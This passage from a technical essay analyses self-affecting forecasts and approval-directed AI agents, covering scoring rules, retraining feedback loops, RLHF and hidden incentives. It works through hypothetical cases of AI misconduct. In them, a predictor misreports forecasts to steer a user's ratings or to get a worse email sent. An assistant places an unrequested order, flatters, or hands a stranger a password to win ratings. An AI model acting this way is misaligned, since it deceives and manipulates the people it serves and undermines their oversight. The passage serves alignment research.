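For a joiner whose response has a slope of 0.3, K = 30 reduces the error to one percentage point. The assistant would display about 71.4%, and she would approve about 70.4% of the time. A larger K would reduce the error further. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the slope of f, not f itself.

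However, the penalty for a misreport now depends enormously on the true probability. With K = 30, a small error near 67% is penalized about 150 times as heavily as an equal error near 50%, and an error near 90% about 26 billion times as heavily as one near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a rule might predict much worse where the penalties are small. They also point out that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other.

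They then proved that every rule has this problem if it keeps the error below a chosen limit for all response functions up to a given steepness. The ratio between its largest and smallest penalties must grow exponentially as the limit shrinks and as the permitted steepness rises. Leaving out extreme probabilities doesn't help, because this holds even for forecasts between 25% and 75%.

The exponential rule is also awkward for an approval predictor because its stake is positive at every forecast, which means the assistant always earns more when the joiner approves. The assistant has hardly any room to misreport, but it still has a reason to want her approval, whatever the draft is like. The mirror image of the rule would give it the same reason to want rejections.

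### Ratings with more than two levels

Suppose the joiner can reject a draft, return it for changes or approve it, and the assistant forecasts a probability for each. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the trick with the exponential rule has no equivalent in this case. For any given limit on the steepness of f, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and that error shrinks only in proportion to the limit.

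Their proof represents the score an honest forecaster would expect as the height of a surface over a triangle, where each point is a forecast for the three ratings. Under a strictly proper rule, the surface is bowl-shaped, and a contour line joins honest forecasts with equal expected scores. Suppose a rater reacts only when the forecast moves along a contour, and her ratings then move uphill, towards outcomes with higher scores. The forecaster can then raise its score by moving its forecast along the contour, away from the truth.

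The score lost by sliding depends on how sharply the contour bends. However the designer shapes the bowl, a closed curve around it has a nearly straight stretch, where sliding loses little. Making the whole surface steeper doesn't help, because it raises the loss and the gain together. With two outcomes, a forecast can only go up or down, so a designer can make the loss from every misreport large compared with the gain.

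This argument guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small. It shows that no rule is perfect, but not that ordinary rules produce large errors. To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations.

They used the quadratic rule with five possible outcomes. Each simulated world had a linear response function, f(p) = Ap, where p lists the five forecast probabilities and A is a five-by-five table. Each column of A gives the true probabilities of the five outcomes when the forecaster is certain of a particular one. The researchers drew every column uniformly at random. They generated 1,000 worlds and kept 948, dropping the 52 where the search for the best forecast took more than two minutes.

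In those 948 worlds, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, measured as a straight-line distance over all five probabilities. That is equivalent to putting about seven percentage points of probability on the wrong outcome. The middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. By the same measure, the error in the 85% example is 0.148. The average distance from the honest forecast was larger, at 0.152.

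The steepness of f correlated only weakly with the error (0.31). Where the honest forecast lay mattered more. A forecaster has little to gain when the outcomes are about equally likely, and more when some are much likelier than others.

These worlds are drawn at random, so displaying "certain to get five stars" could easily make two stars the most common rating. Real raters probably don't respond so arbitrarily. The figure of 0.100 therefore shows that sizeable errors can occur without a specially designed response, but it is a poor estimate of how far off a real approval predictor would be.

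A designer can thus limit the misreporting if she asks the joiner for yes or no, has an upper bound on the joiner's suggestibility, and accepts very uneven penalties. She can't do this if she asks for one to five stars. Splitting the rating into yes/no questions, such as "at least two stars?" and "at least three?", and scoring each with an exponential rule doesn't help, because the sum of those scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the five-star rating, so the impossibility result still applies.

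A rating scale with more levels also gives the joiner more ways to be perfectly predictable. On a yes-or-no scale she has to always approve or always reject, but with five stars she could also give every draft three. The quadratic rule gives an honest forecaster the same score in all of these cases, so the incentive to make her ratings predictable needn't push them towards the ends of the scale.

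### Which honest forecast pays best

Even a forecaster that never misreports can have a choice. The very suggestible joiner of the last section had three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest forecast p has an expected quadratic score of 1 − 2p(1 − p), which gives:

- 0.82 for the forecast of 10%
- 0.52 for the forecast of 60%
- 0.82 for the forecast of 90%

The assistant scores higher when the joiner approves 10% or 90% of drafts, because she is easier to predict when she nearly always does the same thing. Its score is the same at both rates, although for her they are opposite results.

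The forum post proves that every symmetric rule, meaning one that treats approval and rejection alike, gives honest forecasts a higher expected score the further they are from 50%. No strictly proper rule, symmetric or not, would make 60% the best of the three. The expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of p, curving upwards like a bowl, so a forecast that lies between two others can't score higher than both.

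If the assistant may also misreport, the tie disappears. Displaying 100% makes this joiner approve 94.6% of drafts, for an expected score of 0.892, while displaying 0% makes her approve 8.1%, for an expected score of 0.838. The optimal forecast is therefore 100%, because her approval rate happens to be 5.4 points away from that forecast but 8.1 points away from a forecast of 0%.

A designer can break the tie deliberately by using the squared error as a penalty and adding a bonus of one point whenever the joiner approves. The new rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't influence her gets the same expected bonus whatever it reports. But the expected scores of the three honest forecasts become 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the assistant scores best by giving the one that makes her most likely to approve. A bonus for rejections would reverse the order. Anyone who rewards a predictor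 for accuracy and adds something for each approval has in effect adopted such a rule, perhaps without noticing, since the rules with and without the bonus elicit the same reports in tests where the forecasts have no influence.

The same method can make honesty optimal, but only at one probability. In the worked case, deducting 0.8 for every approval cancels the assistant's stake at 70%, which makes 70% its best forecast. The designer would have to know the correct forecast already to choose the right deduction.

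### Audits and repeated ratings

Chan considered auditing as a remedy. In this model, a user can sometimes catch an expert who has misreported, and the expected fine grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability without any influence. The fine moves the forecast closer to that probability, but under a strictly proper rule no finite fine makes the forecast fully honest unless the probability is 0, 50% or 100%. In the worked case, if the expected fine equals the squared distance between the forecast and 70%, on the same scale as the squared-error penalty, the expert's best forecast falls from 85% to about 74%.

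As before, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the fine, while the gain from influencing the joiner is proportional to the exaggeration. Chan's solution is to replace the score for accuracy with a fixed payment and rely on the fine alone. This works in the model, but it assumes that the auditor can tell how far the forecast was from the truth, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a fine on an algorithm.

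Boeken and colleagues take up the question again in their 2025 paper. They first extend the negative results. They consider forecasts that influence the situation in which the outcome occurs, and show that without further assumptions about this influence, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees that a correct forecast scores best, apart from trivial rules that ignore the forecast. Their proof imagines a world where nearly correct forecasts lead to a situation that is hard to predict, while a suitable false one leads to an easy one. (They treat separately the case where a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an action.)

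Their remedy follows from the two columns of error in the table above. An ordinary score penalizes the forecaster for both its own mistake and the unpredictability of the outcome. If the designer could penalize only the mistake, (p − q)², the forecaster would gain nothing by making the joiner more predictable. The designer can't observe q directly, but she can estimate the squared mistake without bias if she sees at least two outcomes produced under the same forecast.

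Suppose that n raters independently judge the same draft with the same forecast p on display, and that a fraction m of them approve. The penalty is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average, the first term overstates the squared mistake because m differs from the true rate by chance, and the second term removes exactly that excess. If ten raters see a forecast of 85% and seven approve, the penalty is 0.0225 − 0.0233, or slightly below zero. A single penalty like that is mostly noise, but the average over many drafts would approach the true squared mistake. For raters like the joiner in the worked case, that average is 0.011 for a forecast of 85% and zero for the honest 70%.

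This doesn't contradict the impossibility results of Oesterheld and colleagues, which concern rules that score one outcome at a time. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimator for numerical outcomes, so the method isn't limited to yes-or-no outcomes. The method requires that an honest forecast exists and that the repeated ratings are independent draws from the same response. A company could arrange such ratings with a panel of raters who don't confer, but a joiner who works alone couldn't, because her second rating of a draft would depend on her memory of the first.

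The method also doesn't determine which honest forecast the assistant makes. If a panel responded to the display as the very suggestible joiner does, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero. The assistant would no longer have a reason to prefer 10% or 90%, but it would have no reason to prefer 60% either.

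## Retraining a predictor on ratings it has influenced

The predictor's training history can determine which honest forecast a very suggestible joiner sees, even though scoring may not. Developers fit an approval predictor to past ratings and refit it as new ratings arrive. If the joiner saw the assistant's forecasts when she gave those ratings, each new predictor is trained partly on the effects of the last one.

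In one cycle, the assistant displays a forecast p beside every draft of a certain kind, and the joiner approves a fraction f(p) of them. The company stores her answers as labels and fits a new predictor to them. Under squared error, the single forecast that best fits a batch of yes-or-no answers is the fraction of yeses, so with enough ratings the new forecast is f(p). The assistant displays that one next, and so on:

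pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) calls the general procedure repeated risk minimisation. Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) the distribution of the data that arise while people use that model. Then θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ), so each model is the best fit to the data its predecessor produced. Retraining can stop changing the model only when the model is performatively stable, which for the joiner means a fixed point of f.

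### Where the cycle ends

For the very suggestible joiner, whose honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, the result depends on the first forecast.

| Rounds of retraining | Started at 65% | Started at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 22.3% |
| 15 | 88.7% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 89.9% | 10.0% |

The joiner and the quality of the drafts are the same in both columns. Any starting value above 60% leads to 90%, and any starting value below 60% leads to 10%.

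A forecast of exactly 60% would reproduce itself, but it is unstable. The slope of f there is 1.225, so each round widens a small gap between the forecast and 60% by about a fifth. The slope is 0.64 at 90% and 0.4 at 10%, so small gaps around those forecasts shrink. If the company refits on 100 ratings at a time, chance will typically put the approval rate about five points away from 60%, and later rounds will tend to move it further away.

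Suppose the first predictor learned from ratings the joiner gave with no forecast on display, when she approved 70% of the drafts. Retraining would take it to 90%. If the company had instead started her with a predictor fitted to a stricter customer, who approves 55%, she would have ended at 10%. The assistant's first predictor, not her opinion of the emails, would therefore decide whether it ended up sending them. (This assumes that she rates every draft, including those the assistant expects her to reject.)

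### When the starting point doesn't matter

The 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining reaches the same stable model from any start. They involve three constants:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. Away from its minimum, it rises at least as fast as γ/2 times the squared distance.
- The loss is jointly smooth with constant β. Its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
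- The data are ε-sensitive to the model. Changing the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε times as much, where the size of a shift is the average distance that probability has to travel.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ\*, and after t rounds

‖θₜ − θ\*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖.

For a single forecast under squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the Lipschitz constant of f. The condition then requires ε < 1, which also guarantees a single fixed point. The mildly suggestible joiner, whose approval rises by three points for every ten points of forecast, meets this condition. With retraining, a forecast that starts at 20% moves to 55%, then 65.5%, then 68.7%, and approaches the honest 70%. The very suggestible joiner doesn't meet the condition, because the slope of her f reaches about 1.25.

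If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. With the contrary joiner, who approves only when the display shows less than 50%, the forecast alternates between 100% and 0% forever. Retraining can still settle when a condition fails, as it does with the very suggestible joiner, though not always on the same forecast.

An approval predictor would normally be a neural network, whose loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a displayed forecast, because the joiner reacts to the number without seeing the parameters.

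Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. No stable forecast exists for the contrary joiner, but fitting to all her past answers still shrinks the swings in the forecast, which goes 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, and on towards 50%. For the very suggestible joiner, old data only slow the drift, because all the earlier ratings lie on the same side of 60%.

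*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) is more optimistic about strong influence, arguing that retraining finds the factors in the outcome that don't depend on the model, even if they are weak beside the model's own effect. For example, if a joiner has f(p) = 0.07 + 0.9p, only seven percentage points of her approval are independent of the displayed forecast, yet retraining slowly converges to 70% from any starting forecast. But her response is a straight line. If it were a curve that crossed the diagonal three times, the model-independent part of the outcome would no longer determine a single forecast.

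### Feedback loops in language-model training

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a kind of approval predictor, and developers often repeat the process with fresh comparisons of the latest model's outputs.

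In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF and measured how much the language model gained predicted approval without gaining real approval. This gap tended to shrink from round to round but didn't disappear, and the best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. For real approval, they used a larger, fixed reward model in place of human raters, so the loop could change only which outputs got rated. The improvement is good evidence that new ratings correct a predictor's mistakes when the rater's standards don't change, but the experiment didn't test raters who adapt.

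Training can be unstable even when people's preferences don't change. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a method that trains directly on preferences, where each model influences the comparisons used to train the next. If the updates are too aggressive and most of the comparisons come from the current model, training can oscillate when people's preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and can collapse to extreme outputs when those preferences form a strong ranking.

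The mix of people rating a model can change even if no individual rater does. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) combines an experiment on how people choose models, fine-tuning on politically structured feedback, and a simulation that couples the two. Models that differ slightly attract different audiences, and training on each audience's feedback makes the models differ more. Pooling feedback across models prevents each one from being trained only on its own audience's feedback.

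*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user's preferences change as the AI is retrained. In each round, the user picks one of several outputs and is more likely to pick one that matches her current tastes. The next AI model trains on these picks, and her tastes drift towards the average of that model's outputs. If the picks are the only training data, every possible output is an equilibrium in which the AI produces only that output and the user has come to like exactly that. An output with a large enough head start becomes the only one produced. The paper assumes this drift, so its result shows only what would follow if exposure changed tastes in this way.

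Wei and colleagues also proved that mixing in enough fixed reference data gives a single equilibrium, whatever the start. The same remedy works for the joiner. If a fifth or more of the labels come from drafts she rated with the display switched off, the combined response is shallow enough to have only one fixed point. With a quarter of the labels from such drafts, of which she approves 70%, the forecast settles at about 77% from any start. When the assistant displays 77%, though, she approves about 79%, so the company has gained independence from the starting point at the cost of a small error. (Counterfactual oversight, which trains on randomly chosen reviews, avoids the mixture.)

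### Training that rewards influence

The drift from 65% to 90% requires no incentive to influence the joiner. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts a forecast p to reduce (p − y)², where y is a stored label that is held fixed. The calculation doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed y.

Retraining therefore stops at the honest forecast of 70% for the mildly suggestible joiner. It would continue to the performatively optimal forecast of 85% only if it also optimized for the gain from making her more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the current data "learning" and moving people towards more predictable outcomes "steering".

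A company can reward steering without intending to. Suppose it gives each of several predictors its own mildly suggestible joiner for a few months, then keeps the predictor with the lowest error. A predictor that displays an exaggerated 85% has an expected squared error of 0.201, against 0.210 for one that displays an honest 70%. Given enough ratings, the company will keep the 85% predictor, even though the training inside each predictor treated the labels as given. If the company had instead tested all the predictors on one shared file of ratings made under a 70% display, the 70% predictor would have had the lower error, 0.210 against 0.2325. The 85% predictor wins the first test because the company judges each predictor on ratings that its own forecasts helped to produce.

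Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the intended forecast for each is 0. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, so a worse forecast now reduces later error.

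Learners trained by plain gradient descent kept their forecasts near 0. Krueger and colleagues then used the same measure of error but added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave the forecast that made their later task easier.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices: cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but adds 1 to its next reward. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should always defect. Yet a standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the bonus from having cooperated before, and the algorithm attributed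 that bonus to the current action. An assistant that learned from daily scores could make the same mistake, because when a display rarely changes, the joiner has usually already adjusted to it.

Reinforcement learning on later ratings explicitly restores the incentive to influence them. If the reward for today's display includes next week's ratings, training strengthens any display that raises those ratings, even by making the joiner more lenient. Krueger and colleagues warn that human feedback doesn't remove this problem, since changing people's preferences can make them easier to satisfy.

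They also tried a remedy that rotates learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in the simple tests but wasn't effective in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced more accurate predictions of clicks and larger changes in users' interests. A later LessWrong post, *Testing for Consequence Blindness in LLMs Using the HI-ADS*, applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models to check whether a system acts on incentives to influence its surroundings.

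### What held-out accuracy misses

Developers usually check a predictor on held-out cases, which are not used in training. If the company holds out every fifth draft, the joiner has still seen a forecast beside each of them. If the predictor has drifted to 10%, she will approve 10% of the held-out drafts, and if it has drifted to 90%, she will approve 90%, so its forecasts will match her ratings in both cases.

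A model can pass this check and still cause serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model learns from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit. They die earlier as a result, which matches the forecast.

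An example with invented numbers shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that when everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of the slow-tumour group and 50% of the fast-tumour group survived six months. If the fast-tumour group then goes untreated, its survival falls to 30%. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the extra deaths widen the gap in survival between the two groups.

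A calibration check would at first reveal an error, since the model forecasts 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. After retraining, the model correctly forecasts 30%, so the check no longer finds an error, and the hospital has what looks like an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

Rising accuracy can also be a good sign. In the simple setting van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, if the hospital had previously treated nobody and began treating patients with good forecasts, a rise in AUC would mean the model had helped. One can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether a rise is good or bad. One also has to know what the hospital did before and what treatment does for each group.

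Testing on current users can also mislead because they may respond to predictions differently from the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. For example, users accustomed to an assistant might follow the predictions it displays, while new customers react against them.

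To measure how a forecast influences ratings, a company has to vary the forecast while keeping the draft the same. If the assistant always gives the same forecast for the same kind of draft, no analysis can separate the effect of the draft from the effect of the forecast, even if the company has recorded the forecasts (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*). Adding randomness to the forecasts is one of the remedies the paper gives.

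At the 90% fixed point, the company could randomly display 85% beside some drafts and 95% beside others. The very suggestible joiner would approve about 86% of the first group and 93% of the second, and the company could reliably detect that difference with several hundred ratings from each group. It would learn that its display affects her, but it couldn't tell from such small variations that 10% is also a stable forecast.

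### Accurate forecasts of the worst outcome

Retraining can even select the worst of several accurate forecasts. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study groups whose members each decide whether to cooperate at a cost. Everyone risks a loss unless enough members cooperate. A forecaster announces who will cooperate, and in the simplest version everyone believes the forecast. Each member then cooperates only if the forecast implies that the group would be exactly one cooperator short without them.

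Suppose a group of 100 people is safe only if at least 50 of them cooperate. If the forecaster names exactly 50 people as cooperators, each of them expects the other 49 to cooperate and does so too, while the remaining 50 see that they aren't needed. The forecast is correct and everyone is safe. If the forecaster names 60, nobody thinks their own effort is necessary, so nobody cooperates. The retrained forecaster then predicts zero cooperators, and this forecast stays correct because no one can reach 50 alone.

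A first forecast of 49 also fails, one round later, because it brings out 51 people and a forecast of 51 then brings out none. Only a first forecast of exactly 50 succeeds. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely as the first forecast, the group ends with no cooperation about 99% of the time. Góis and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of random starts, the chance of any other ending in a group of N people shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. They write that repeated risk minimisation "can accidentally minimize welfare". When they instead trained forecasters to increase the number of successful groups, cooperation rose but accuracy fell.

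The proof assumes that people trust the forecast completely and that everyone in the group is affected by everyone else's choice. It therefore doesn't cover a joiner who rates her own assistant's emails, but it could cover a panel of reviewers who must share the work of reading drafts closely. If the reviewers were told that plenty of colleagues would read a draft carefully, each of them would skim it. A retrained predictor would then forecast that nobody reads the draft closely, and it would be correct every time.

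## Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval

The joiner saw most of the forecasts considered so far on a display. An approval-directed agent may act on its forecasts without showing her anything. Whether it still has the problems of self-affecting forecasts depends on what influences her rating.

If the rater sees the forecast before rating an action, the agent has all the problems of self-fulfilling forecasts, because the rating can respond to the forecast. If she sees no forecast but rates the action after it has taken effect, the agent can favour actions that improve their own ratings, and some designs again have several forecasts that would each prove correct. If her rating depends only on the action, no forecast can change it, so there is no fixed-point problem. Even then, the forecasts determine which actions the agent takes, and therefore which forecasts are tested.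 A predictor scored for accuracy can use this to raise its score by forecasting low approval for good actions so that the agent doesn't take them.

### Ratings that depend only on the action

If the joiner's rating of each action doesn't depend on what the agent forecasts or does, each action has its own flat response function. The forecasts together determine which action the agent takes, but taking one action doesn't change the ratings of the others.

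Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval works only if each forecast is conditional on an action. A forecast of the rating that the assistant will receive this evening could affect its own target, because that rating depends on what the assistant decides to do today. That decision doesn't change the rating that the rater would give a particular draft.

The rest is ordinary optimisation of approval. The assistant searches for actions that the joiner will rate highly, and she may misjudge some of them, such as a draft worded to charm her. The search also favours actions whose approval the assistant has overestimated. Suppose it has twenty drafts that she would all rate 0.6, and its forecasts miss by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest forecast will typically be about 0.79. The assistant sends that draft and she rates it 0.6. Her rating exposes the error,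 so the forecast was not self-fulfilling.

Christiano writes in *In defense of maximization* that he has no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval seems especially problematic, but that he would still feel more comfortable with systems that don't look for clever ways to exploit their users. His original post on Arbital suggests making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. The agent would then take a reasoning step, such as looking for drafts that the joiner tends to overrate, only if she would approve of it. Christiano thinks the most important question for further research on the design is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

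### An action that improves its own rating

Suppose the joiner is running low on oak. The assistant can ask her whether to reorder, or it can order more without asking. She rates asking 0.8. She would rate ordering without asking 0.3 beforehand, because she doesn't want software spending her money, but 0.9 once the oak has arrived and she has started using it.

If the assistant forecasts the verdict the user would give before the action, it predicts 0.8 for asking first and 0.3 for placing the order, so it asks first. If it forecasts the rating she will record, it predicts 0.8 for asking and 0.9 for ordering, so it places the order. These forecasts are accurate, and each action has only one accurate forecast, so the assistant hasn't picked a convenient fixed point out of several. Forecasting the recorded rating accurately is enough to make it prefer the action that changes her mind.

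She may be right to change her mind, for instance if the assistant knew that the price of oak was about to rise and she didn't. But if she already has all the assistant's information, seeing the results shouldn't predictably raise her rating. If she expected the results to move her verdict to 0.9 on average, and she trusted that later verdict, she would give 0.9 now. By the law of total expectation, a consistent estimate today equals the average of the estimates one expects to hold after learning more. So if the assistant tells her everything it knows and she still gives the order 0.3 in advance, the later 0.9 probably has another source, perhaps that she has grown used to purchases she didn't ask for.

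### The claim that Arthur won't manipulate Hugh

Christiano discusses manipulation in the hardest version of his design, where Arthur has to learn what approval is from the ratings Hugh enters. He writes that "Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward it will receive.

The claim depends on how Arthur compares actions. An agent like AIXI considers each action in turn and predicts everything that would follow from it. Arthur compares actions using a single set of expectations about what Hugh will later enter.

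Suppose Hugh rates a plain reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.55, but the flattering one would put him in a good mood and raise every rating he gives by 0.15. An agent that compares consequences expects 0.6 for the plain reply and 0.7 for the flattering one, so it flatters him. Arthur expects Hugh to rate the plain reply 0.05 higher than the flattering one in either mood, so he sends the plain reply.

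The claim therefore holds when an action shifts all of Hugh's ratings equally. Ordering the oak is different, because it raises the rating of ordering and leaves the rating of asking at 0.8. Let q be the probability Arthur gives to placing the order. The expected rating of ordering is then

0.3(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.3 + 0.6q,

which exceeds 0.8 when q is above about 83%. So Arthur asks if he expects to ask, and orders if he is fairly sure that he will order. Either expectation comes true.

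Christiano's caveat, that the forecast depends on Arthur's predictions about himself, covers this case. There are again two self-consistent answers, and the rule for choosing actions doesn't specify which one Arthur should start from. His history might determine this. An assistant that had worked for a customer who let it order freely before coming to the joiner would expect to order, and would keep ordering.

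The claim also depends on Hugh rating actions that Arthur didn't take. If the joiner rates only what the assistant has done, she has rated orders she didn't ask for only after they were delivered. A predictor fitted to those ratings learns directly to predict 0.9 for such an order, so the assistant places it regardless of what it expected itself to do.

Defenders of approval direction reply that training does not select the agent's policy for the ratings it earns. Training fits the predictor to the joiner's ratings, and the agent follows the predictor. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high rating, including manipulation. They argue that a faulty predictor makes the agent clumsy but not hostile, because few policies would succeed in gaining control of the ratings, and an agent is unlikely to acquire one unless training selects for it.

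This is a good answer to worries about long campaigns. If winning the joiner over took a month of small favours, each with a lower forecast than some alternative, the assistant would never start. It is a weaker answer to the oak order, which takes a single step and no planning. The assistant chooses that order because the predictor has learned, correctly, that she rates such orders highly afterwards.

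A 2026 forum post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the defence in a form that does deal with the order. IDA is a training scheme of Christiano's, which the post rejects while trying to save the idea of approval direction. Following the alignment researcher Abram Demski, the post compares approval-directed agents to agents that might tamper with their own utility functions. If such an agent evaluates every plan with its current utility function, a plan to rewrite that function generally scores badly, and the agent drops it. Similarly, if the overseer as she is today evaluates a plan to brainwash her, she rates it low, however pleased she would be afterwards. By that standard, the unasked order earns 0.3.

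In the post's example, a man called Alex greatly admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise with a successful deception. But while planning it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled, and that counts against the plan.

Demski saw two obstacles to building an AI that works like this. First, no human could inspect the billions of plans involved, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the human's judgment, and the substitute may judge plans differently than she would. Second, a substitute limited to her knowledge can't evaluate a plan that uses concepts she has never encountered. The post offers no solution to either. Training on recorded ratings would make the first obstacle worse, because the substitute would then imitate the joiner's judgment after she already has her oak.

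### Labels that take effect because the agent expects them

Christiano describes a more disturbing loop near the end of the Arbital post. Someone other than Hugh might gain the ability to enter ratings. Depending on the design, those fraudulent ratings could influence Arthur as soon as he expects them. In the most pathological case, the resulting change in his behaviour gives the fraudster access in the first place.

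For example, a stranger emails the joiner's assistant and asks for the password to her rating log. If the assistant keeps the password to itself, she will later rate refusing 0.7 and complying 0.05. If it sends the password, the stranger will log in and give complying 1 and refusing 0. With q as the assistant's probability of complying, the expected ratings are

- 0.05 + 0.95q for complying
- 0.7 − 0.7q for refusing

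Complying has the higher predicted approval once q exceeds about 39%. An assistant that thinks it will probably comply therefore does so, the stranger enters the ratings the assistant expected, and the logged ratings match its forecast. The threshold is much lower than the 83% for the oak because the stranger also marks down the alternative.

Christiano calls most such exceptions obscure, but he considers the version that learns from examples particularly prone to them and wouldn't use it where the stakes are high. The loop can arise only if the agent's action affects who gives the rating. If the target were the joiner's own verdict on the stranger's request, given before any reply, the stranger's later entries would not matter, provided that the predictor had learned to tell the joiner's ratings from the stranger's.

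### When approval depends on a habit

Hugh's rating of an action can depend on how often Arthur takes it. Suppose Hugh enjoys occasional initiative but dislikes being routinely bypassed. If Arthur acts without asking in a fraction q of cases, Hugh rates doing so at 1 − q. He always rates asking at 0.4.

If Arthur always takes the action with the highest rating, he has no consistent way to behave:

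- If he never acts unasked, Hugh would rate doing so 1, so he should act.
- If he always acts unasked, Hugh rates it 0, so he should ask.

This case is like the contrary joiner, and the jump here comes from Arthur's choice. Hugh's rating changes smoothly with q, but Arthur switches abruptly from acting to asking when the rating of acting falls below 0.4.

Arthur can make his forecasts consistent again by randomising. If he acts unasked 60% of the time, Hugh rates acting 0.4, the same as asking, so either choice satisfies the rule of taking the highest-rated action. However, the rule doesn't require him to act 60% of the time. An agent that only tends to choose the higher-rated action, and does so more often as the gap grows, gets close to 60% without having to calculate it. One common formula sets the probability of acting at q = 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is the forecast for acting minus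 the forecast for asking. With it, Arthur acts about 57% of the time. Because q now changes continuously with the forecasts, the fixed-point argument of 1954 guarantees a solution.

In this case, Hugh's rating would still depend on the forecasts even if he judged each action before Arthur took it, because he already knows Arthur's habits and they affect his rating.

The consistent solution isn't the one Hugh likes best, either. His average rating over all cases is q(1 − q) + 0.4(1 − q). This is 0.40 at the consistent solution, q = 0.6, but reaches its maximum of 0.49 at q = 0.3. Each unasked action slightly lowers Hugh's opinion of the others, and an agent that compares one action at a time ignores this effect. The policy at q = 0.6 is performatively stable, but the performatively optimal policy is q = 0.3. To find it, Arthur would have to take the effect on Hugh's ratings into account when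 choosing how often to act. Christiano hoped to keep this kind of reasoning out of the design, although here it would only make Arthur more considerate.

### A predictor scored only on the action taken

In the simplest case, each rating depends only on the action, so no forecast can influence a rating. Accuracy scores can still reward false forecasts.

The assistant is choosing between two emails. Email X chases a late supplier, and the joiner would approve it with probability 0.7. Email Y answers a customer's complaint with a limerick, and she would approve it with probability 0.05. The assistant sends the email with the higher forecast, and she approves or rejects it. The developers then use the quadratic rule to score the predictor only on its forecast for the email that was sent.

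| Forecast for X | Forecast for Y | Email sent | Chance that she approves | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | X | 70% | 0.58 |
| 0% | 5% | Y | 5% | 0.905 |

The predictor can get Y, the limerick, sent by reporting a 0% chance that she will approve of X. This improves its score because it is easier to predict whether she will approve of the limerick. The false forecast doesn't lower its score, since she never rates X.

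In the earlier example of the mildly suggestible joiner, the predictor lost some accuracy by displaying 85%, and an auditor could have found the gap between that and the true 74.5%. Here the auditor would find that the predictor's 5% matched the joiner's 5% approval, so only a rating of X could expose the false forecast.

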